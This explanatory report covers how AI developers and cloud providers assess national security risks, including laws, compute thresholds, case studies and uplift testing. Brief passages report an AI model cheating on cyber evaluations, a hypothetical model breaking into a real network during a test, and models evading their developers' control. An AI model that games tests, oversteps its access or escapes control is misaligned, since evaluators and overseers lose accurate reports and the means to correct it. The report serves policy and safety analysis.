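# National security risk assessment by frontier AI developers and cloud compute providers

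## Developers, compute providers and the sources of their duties

In the AI industry, a national security risk assessment is a documented judgement of how a company's products could harm a state's defence, critical infrastructure, intelligence work or population. It covers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the company's safeguards are sufficient. Governments now seek these assessments from two kinds of company. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, rent out the computing power for training and running models. Google is both a frontier developer and a compute provider.

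Developers and compute providers hold different evidence. A developer can test whether its model writes working attack software. A compute provider may know that a customer with an obscure owner has rented ten thousand chips for three months, without knowing what the chips are calculating.

### The supply chain and what each company sees

The supply chain begins with a chip maker such as Nvidia, which designs AI accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A data centre operator houses tens of thousands of these chips and supplies power, cooling and network connections. A cloud company rents out the machines over the internet, so customers can use servers, storage and networking without buying hardware. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The developer trains its model on those machines and later runs it there for users,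 who send in requests (prompts) and get answers back.

One company often fills several of these roles. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that any duty on compute providers must also cover in-house compute. Otherwise, a developer with its own data centre could avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer.

A chip maker knows who bought a shipment but little about how the chips are used after delivery. A developer can learn far more about its model. Before release, it can test the model on dangerous tasks, with the safeguards on or off, to measure what the model can do. When it serves the model from machines it controls, it can also search prompts and answers for misuse, as far as its privacy terms allow. It cannot see the prompts or answers when someone else runs a copy of the model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on other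 hardware.

Compute providers work from different records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of others. They classified the information providers hold by how easily a customer could disguise it.

| Kind of record | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Much of it |
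| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
| Readings from the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from single machines (only some providers collect these) | How busy the chips and their memory are | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

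Risk is hard to assess because the most important fact about a customer, their identity, is also among the easiest to fake. Chip hours are nearly impossible to fake, but they don't show what the customer used the chips for.

Providers can use chip hours to calculate a ceiling on how much training a customer can have done, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Training is measured in operations, which are single calculations, usually one multiplication or addition, that a chip performs while a model learns. The ceiling is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second and by the length of the rental in seconds. A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days can perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations on them. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on its own machines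 without inspecting the customer's code, but the customer may also have rented a second cluster from a competitor. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted providers to report in a common format, so that a regulator could add up the figures.

Providers can also often tell what kind of work a cluster is doing. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart, but doubt the figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

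Later work has made power use look more promising. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of one chip to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected training in simulated power readings for a whole facility. Power readings still cannot show whether the model being trained will forecast weather or write malware.

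### Compute thresholds and the steps of an assessment

Several laws therefore impose duties above a compute threshold, a set number of training operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Computing power can be measured beforehand, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs. The argument assumes that ability keeps rising with computing power. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument. A threshold is therefore better used to trigger an assessment than to replace one.

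The assessment has six steps: identify, analyse, compare with a tolerance, mitigate, record and repeat. For example, a developer with a new model identifies a path to harm, such as an unskilled attacker using the model to break into a water utility. It analyses how much the model raises that attacker's chance of success above what other tools allow, how many people might try, and what damage would follow. It then compares the result with a tolerance, which is the level of risk that the company or a regulator has agreed to accept. The company or regulator should set the tolerance before the results are known, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the results acceptable.

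If the risk is too high, the developer reduces it by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching accounts for signs of attack, or limiting who gets access. It then analyses the remaining risk. It records the evidence, the reasoning and the name of whoever approved the decision, so that an outsider can check them. It repeats the process when the model changes or someone finds a way around the safeguards.

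A compute provider can follow the same six steps, but the harm it assesses would come through a customer, such as a shell company renting chips for a foreign weapons laboratory. Heim and colleagues sketched a procedure in which the provider lists the hardware packages large enough for frontier training, verifies the identity of anyone who wants one, asks what the customer intends to do, and checks the answer against the machine readings. If the readings are ambiguous, the provider investigates further.

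When a developer should do all this is disputed. Belfield proposed that regulators eventually require an assessment before a frontier training run begins. The developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, with evidence on expected abilities, details of its security and a plan for testing. Regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. That seems optimistic, because companies write those plans for people who already want the run to go ahead, and they would now have to persuade a regulator who may not.

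### Five sources of duty

What a company risks by skipping an assessment, or doing it badly, depends on where the duty comes from.

Statutes are the firmest source of duties. The main examples for developers are California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. A public authority can enforce such laws, a breach can bring statutory penalties, and the duties remain in force after a change of government unless lawmakers repeal them.

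Export-control rules also rest on statute, but officials can change them much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. A company that goes ahead without the licence risks fines, loss of its export privileges and, if the breach was wilful, prosecution. BIS had already applied export controls to models before its 2026 remote access rule applied them to rented computing power.

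In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, BIS restricted foreign access to it by such a letter. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent triggers were a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's compute providers. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were US citizens and which were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. While they were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship, which developers had seldom needed to know before.

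If one party breaks a contract, the other can end the agreement or sue for its losses. Heim and colleagues found that compute providers widely cut off accounts that break their terms of service. Providers could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's content. Contracts also bind developers to government customers, which can retaliate in ways that ordinary customers cannot. When Anthropic tried to limit how US agencies used its models, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

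A company that breaks a public voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each firm agreed to monitor its models' abilities, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each also promised an internal team to check its controls, an external auditor to assess them and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign it.

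An informal government request carries no legal penalty and often has no public text. The Mondaq briefing cites press reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) object to this approach because officials set the terms case by case through back channels, leaving companies no stable rule to follow or contest.

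Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials on its risks, but the government still imposed export controls. The Mondaq briefing cites this as a reason to doubt that companies are free to refuse voluntary review. The episode is weaker evidence than the briefing suggests, because the controls followed reports about the model's safeguards, not a refusal to cooperate. It does show that BIS can shut off foreign access to a model within hours, and a company weighing an informal request will have that in mind.

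### From Executive Order 14110 to "Super Intelligence"

The first US attempt to make developers report on these risks was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023).

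Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce published standards for these tests, the reports had to include results from any tests the developer had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

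The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds, or under twelve days.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Cloud companies were thus to report on their customers, while developers reported on their models, which matches the information each has. The cloud rules did not cover domestic customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to close.

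President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. SC Media noted that this halted the requirements for continuous monitoring and reporting. Three days later Trump signed another order which, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), directed his advisers to look for actions taken under the old order that hindered the new policy. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it by revoking the order.

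Security review returned in 2026 in a milder form. In May, the White House called off the signing of a new order about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned him that voluntary review could turn into licensing. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit models for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks.

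On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new name alone doesn't change any company's duties. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations or contracts.

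Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that, outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, so a search for current US rules has to use both terms.

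## What makes an AI risk a national security risk

A company assessing national security risks first has to decide which harms count, and no official text gives a complete list. Legislators, the White House and export-control officials each drew up a list for their own purposes, so a harm at the top of one may not appear in another.

### What the official lists cover and omit

California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, the definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

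- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition oddly excludes an attack that blacks out a city if a hacker directs the model through each step, but includes the same attack if the hacker starts the model and leaves it to run unsupervised. The legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking without this condition in its findings at the head of the law, so a developer that assesses only what the definition covers will miss part of what worried the legislators.

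SB 53 also excludes information that anyone could find in similar form in a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act originally aimed to prevent "critical harm", which *Guide to the RAISE Act* summarises as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property or money, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, but adds that a fall in share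 value does not count as property damage.

The EU AI Act uses a third term, "systemic risk". Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The chapter sets no minimum number of deaths, but a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

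Developers who follow the code must also look for risks beyond those four. The chapter's examples include major accidents, economic security, concentration of power, privacy and animal welfare. Many of these have little to do with national security, and the examples omit espionage and a hostile army's use of AI.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary review, is much narrower. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that could guide a novice through making nerve gas but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order's opening section also promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the tests do not measure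 that risk.

The widest list of threats from hostile states appears in the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS warns that rented computing power could produce models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It also lists cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". BIS offers these threats as examples, and does not mention accidents or models that escape control.

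| Harm | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU Code's four named risks | EO 14409's model tests | BIS preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, with expert-level help | Yes | No | Yes, as weapons of mass destruction |
| Advanced conventional weapons | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack that a human directs | No | Yes, if large and sophisticated | Yes | Yes |
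| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes, if large and sophisticated | Yes | Not separately |
| Loss of control over a model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Espionage | No | Only through cyberattacks | Only through cyber abilities | Yes |
| Theft of models or algorithms | Only if it leads to a listed harm | As a source of risk | No | Yes |
| Manipulation or disinformation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
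| Government dependence on one supplier | No | No | No | No |

California and New York wrote their definitions of catastrophic risk around events that kill people or damage property. Neither definition would cover an intelligence service using a model to read a government's mail for ten years, because that would do neither. BIS wrote its list around what a hostile state could gain, so the list would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals. A company that worked from only one of these texts would leave out harms that another government body considers serious.

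### A working definition

The lists differ on how large the harm must be, who causes it, and what it damages. A definition that covers all the lists has to settle these three questions.

The easiest question to settle is what the harm damages. Harm to a company's customers or reputation counts as a national security risk only if it also affects the state's defence, infrastructure, intelligence work or population.

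Scale is harder to judge, because a fixed threshold can mislead. If a model helped a hundred poisoners kill 40 people each in separate incidents, 4,000 people would die, but no single incident would pass California's threshold. A bus crash could kill 50 people without threatening national security. A better test is whether the institutions that normally deal with harm, such as police, courts, insurers and product regulators, could contain or repair it. The legal thresholds are still useful as a warning that a harm is probably too large for those institutions to handle.

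A model that causes a disaster on its own can be a national security risk, so the definition should not require a hostile actor. But the actor does affect how large an act must be to qualify. Police can arrest a domestic fraudster but not a foreign intelligence service, so a hostile state can create a national security risk with a much smaller act, such as copying one submarine design.

As a working definition, an AI product or rented computing power poses a national security risk if it could materially contribute to harm to a state's defence, critical infrastructure, intelligence work or population, and the harm would be too large or too lasting for ordinary institutions to contain or repair.

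Whether an AI risk counts as a national security risk depends on which state's security the assessor is considering. A model that helps American spies benefits the US but threatens the security of the country they are spying on. SB 53 avoids the problem by excluding lawful activity of the US federal government. A developer with customers in forty countries can't avoid it so easily, so it should say in its assessment which state's security it is judging.

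Most product safety problems do not meet the scale test for a national security risk. If a chatbot gives thousands of people bad advice about their medicines, the harm may be grave, but regulators can order a correction and the victims can sue. The same fault in software that runs a national ambulance service could meet the test. Ordinary crime, such as a gang using a model to defraud pensioners, is likewise a matter for the police unless it does enough damage to stop banks from processing payments.

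Economic competition is the hardest to separate from national security risk, because governments often describe it in security terms. If a foreign developer wins customers with a cheaper model, its American competitors lose money but the state's defences are unharmed. If the developer built that model from stolen weights, the theft may also have given a hostile government abilities it would otherwise have lacked. A security assessment should measure those abilities and treat the lost sales as a commercial harm.

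### Is helping a rival's AI industry a harm in itself?

The BIS rule aims to make it harder for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia) to train advanced models on US chips. BIS does not have to show that a particular company works for an army.

The argument is that large amounts of computing power make advanced models possible, and advanced models can support military and intelligence work, so anyone who supplies the computing power contributes to that work, whatever the customer intended. The argument is stronger because today's models have broad abilities, and one that writes good commercial software can usually write attack software too. A compute provider also normally can't inspect what its customers train.

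The last step is the weak one, because a model that can support military work won't necessarily be used for it. Such use is much more likely at a laboratory with army contracts than at a start-up that reads X-rays. If any help to a rival's industry counted as a security harm, publishing a research paper would count too, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

BIS does not go that far. Its rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, because BIS considers that they "do not pose the same national security threat". These systems help Chinese companies make money, so BIS evidently accepts a rival's commercial success but objects to the spread of advanced models that a military could use.

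Under the working definition, helping a rival's AI industry is a step towards harm. How large a step this is depends on the amount of computing power and on the customer's links to a military or intelligence service. A compute provider has to follow the licensing rules whatever its own estimate of the risk, but it can still use that estimate to decide which customers to examine most closely.

### Five routes to harm

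The same harm can come about in different ways, and assessing each one requires different evidence. Sorting risks by how the harm would come about shows which company is best placed to assess them.

| Route | Example | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A user gets a model to write software that attacks a water utility | The developer, if it serves the model itself |
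| Theft | A foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights | Whoever stores the weights, often developer and compute provider together |
| Models acting outside their instructions | A model breaks into a real company's network during a test | The developer |
| Computing power supplied to hostile states | A shell company rents chips to train a model for a weapons laboratory | The compute provider |
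| Dependence on one supplier | An army plans its operations with a model that the supplier then withdraws | The government customer, with technical facts from the supplier |

An attacker can combine these routes. A hostile state might steal a model's weights, rent chips through a shell company to run them, and use the model against a power grid. The developer might detect the theft and the compute provider might notice an odd customer, but neither would see the whole attack. If each company assessed only its own part, both could honestly conclude that the remaining risk was small.

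Unlike the other routes, dependence can cause harm without an attack. A supplier can go bankrupt, lose a data centre, change its terms or obey another government's order. Dependence is also the only harm in the earlier table that none of the four columns covers. The EU Code comes closest, with "concentration of power" among its further examples.

### Hard case: weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The newer US post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

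This case easily meets the definition. Governments, banks and utilities depend on encryption, and no court or insurer could make information secret again after a foreign intelligence service had read it. The danger came from knowledge that the companies had produced by testing their own products, so an assessment that began when a model went on sale would have missed it. No customer had misused a model, nobody had reported a theft, and the models were doing what the researchers asked.

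The discovery fits some of the official lists better than others. It fits the cyber focus of Executive Order 14409, the EU's category of cyber offence and BIS's mention of espionage. It fits SB 53 poorly, because a spy who quietly decrypts diplomatic messages causes no deaths or property damage.

Outsiders can't tell how urgent the risk is. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the NSA had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems a few days earlier. Both statements can be true, because an attack may take months to turn into a working tool, but an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and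 organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer.

According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies defended the testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

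The strength of that defence depends on how long an adversary would need to find the same flaw alone, which nobody knows. If it would take six months, the research gives defenders a six-month head start, but a leak would give the adversary the flaw six months early. The case for continuing therefore depends on the companies' security. Both say that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened protection around their most capable models. These are the right measures for this risk, but outsiders cannot check how well they work.

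### Hard case: Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The government and the companies broadly agreed that a danger existed in the cryptography case, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic itself was the danger.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026.

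The government issued designations under two statutes, and the courts split. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that she found it both invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

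The California ruling does not cancel the FASCSA designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it under the ruling.

The government's case rests on Anthropic's control over Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and the Pentagon feared that the company might alter it to block tasks the military considered necessary and contractually permitted. According to the court's opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, officials were alarmed when an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas mission. They worried that the software might stop working and endanger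 troops. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

Anthropic replied that FASCSA addresses malicious conduct. The act refers to a person who "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed with it, and that the Pentagon had made no finding of malice. It also argued that the designation punished its speech and denied it due process.

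In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson likewise rejected the majority's reading of the act. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In the California case, Lin had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

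The working definition supports part of each side's case. If an army relies on a model it can't replace, and the supplier can change or withdraw that model, its defence is at risk, and a lawsuit over the contract would come too late to repair the damage. The Pentagon was entitled to assess that risk, and Anthropic's motives would not reduce it.

But the evidence in the case is much stronger for dependence than for sabotage. A customer can plan around a restriction announced in advance or buy from someone else, but can't do either in response to a secret change. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That is true of nearly every AI developer, so the test doesn't identify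 which suppliers are unusually dangerous.

In a brief filed on 20 October, 17 former national security officials argued that a genuine finding requires an agency to identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasons before it acts. They said the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards. The majority accepted that urgency justified the hurried procedure, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the government kept using ClaudeGov after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the model might fail at any moment.

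On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

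Whatever the court decides, developers with government customers now have reason to assess how much those customers depend on their models before a dispute begins: which tasks the model will refuse, who can change it, and how long the customer could manage without it. Compute providers face similar questions, since they can also cut off a service. The former officials warn, though, that if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, developers may build fewer safeguards or write less about the ones they have.

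### Hard case: influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, usually by hiding who is behind it. Official texts differ on whether it belongs in a security assessment. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" without defining it. The EU Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave it out, and the tests under Executive Order 14409 cover only cyber abilities.

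*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report written mostly by contributors from Chinese companies and institutions, lists "information integrity" among its three most pressing concerns, along with criminal misuse and risks to critical systems. It judges that all three have already caused considerable real harm. "Information integrity" covers much more than covert campaigns by states, and the report excludes military uses of AI. Its ranking is therefore a reason to take false information seriously, but weak evidence that influence operations threaten national security.

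The main difficulty in assessing influence operations is measuring the harm. A model can produce a million posts overnight, but they do no damage if nobody reads or believes them. Even when opinion shifts during a campaign, the campaign may not be the cause. A blackout leaves a record of who lost power and for how long, but an influence operation may leave only a count of its posts, which measures the operator's effort better than the harm done.

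Defining the category too widely is also dangerous. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and some of it is dishonest. If all large-scale persuasion with AI counted as a security risk, a government could ask developers to restrict its domestic critics and call the request a security measure.

The working definition covers a narrower category. A covert campaign by a foreign state qualifies if it could plausibly disrupt a military mobilisation, turn people against an evacuation order during an attack, or prevent an election from producing a result the population accepts. Misleading advertisements from a domestic party do not qualify, no matter how many it sends out. Many real campaigns will fall between these two cases, especially when a foreign state pays local people to spread arguments they already believe.

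Older and cheaper models can already write passable propaganda, so a frontier developer learns little about the added risk by testing whether its new model can. A better target is the persuasion described in the EU Code, which takes place over several turns of conversation and is tailored to one person who does not realise that anyone is trying to influence them. A developer can test whether its new model changes people's minds more often than its last one did. A compute provider can contribute much less, because generating text takes little computing power compared with frontier training and so hardly stands out in the provider's records.

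## Assessing whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks

To assess misuse by customers, a developer has to measure its model's uplift, which is how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with the model than with other tools. A model that reproduces text from a chemistry textbook gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming, because the attacker could get the same information from the book.

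The closest thing to official US instructions for this work is still a draft. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, issued a second version of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The guidance sets seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how the company manages all this. It covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. NIST gives compute providers the narrower job of protecting the stored weights and working with the developer to make that protection proportionate to the risk.

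NIST closed the comment period on its draft guidelines on 15 March 2025, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version. The draft is based partly on the revoked Executive Order 14110. A developer can use it as a checklist but can't cite it as settled US policy.

### From a threat scenario to a test

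An assessor begins by writing down who the attacker is, what they want to do and what they already have. A scenario such as "terrorists use AI to make a weapon" is too vague to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is specific enough to build tests around. It describes people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It also describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. These need separate tests because a model may greatly help the first group without giving the second any new information.

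The assessor then looks for the step that limits the attacker. An attack is a series of tasks, and NIST points out that a model may help with only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has four independent steps, which an attacker without AI completes with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 50%. The whole plan then succeeds about 4% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 4.5%. A model that lifts the third step from 10% to 30% raises it to about 12%, so a mediocre test score on that step could indicate much more danger than a perfect score on the first.

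The main obstacle differs between weapons. In biology it is often practical skill or rare expertise, which is why Anthropic asks whether a model can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. For a nuclear weapon it is usually material such as enriched uranium, which no model can supply. NIST notes that controls on physical materials may matter far more than any information a model can provide. In a cyberattack nearly every step happens on a computer, so a model with the right tools may be able to carry out the whole attack itself.

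Next, the developer tests the model on the limiting step. It first removes the safeguards, to measure what the model could do for someone who gets past them. It also has to give the model the tools, time and money that a real attacker would have, because a test with too small a budget can underrate the model. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study that drew on 291 cyber tasks and ten professional security experts. With a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about 3.1 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With ten million tokens, it succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 10.5 hours, more than three times as long.

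Scores can also overstate what a model can do. The security firm Irregular ran cyber tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that some of the model's success came from breaking the rules of the test. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of the runs as well as count the right answers.

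### Comparing people with and without the model

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, so testing the model alone isn't enough to measure it. The most direct test is a controlled trial in which some people work with the model, others have only the internet, and everyone attempts the same task.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, which describes Anthropic's tests, the group with only internet access scored 25% on average and the group using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help novices, so it released the model with stronger protections. That was a reasonable response to weak evidence. The groups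 were small, the margins of error were about 13 percentage points each way, and nobody had to carry out the plan.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks modelled on work with viruses, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people against five. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

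That range runs from the models lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect among novices in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Together with Anthropic's result, it suggests that a model can improve a written plan much more easily than it can improve someone's hands-on work.

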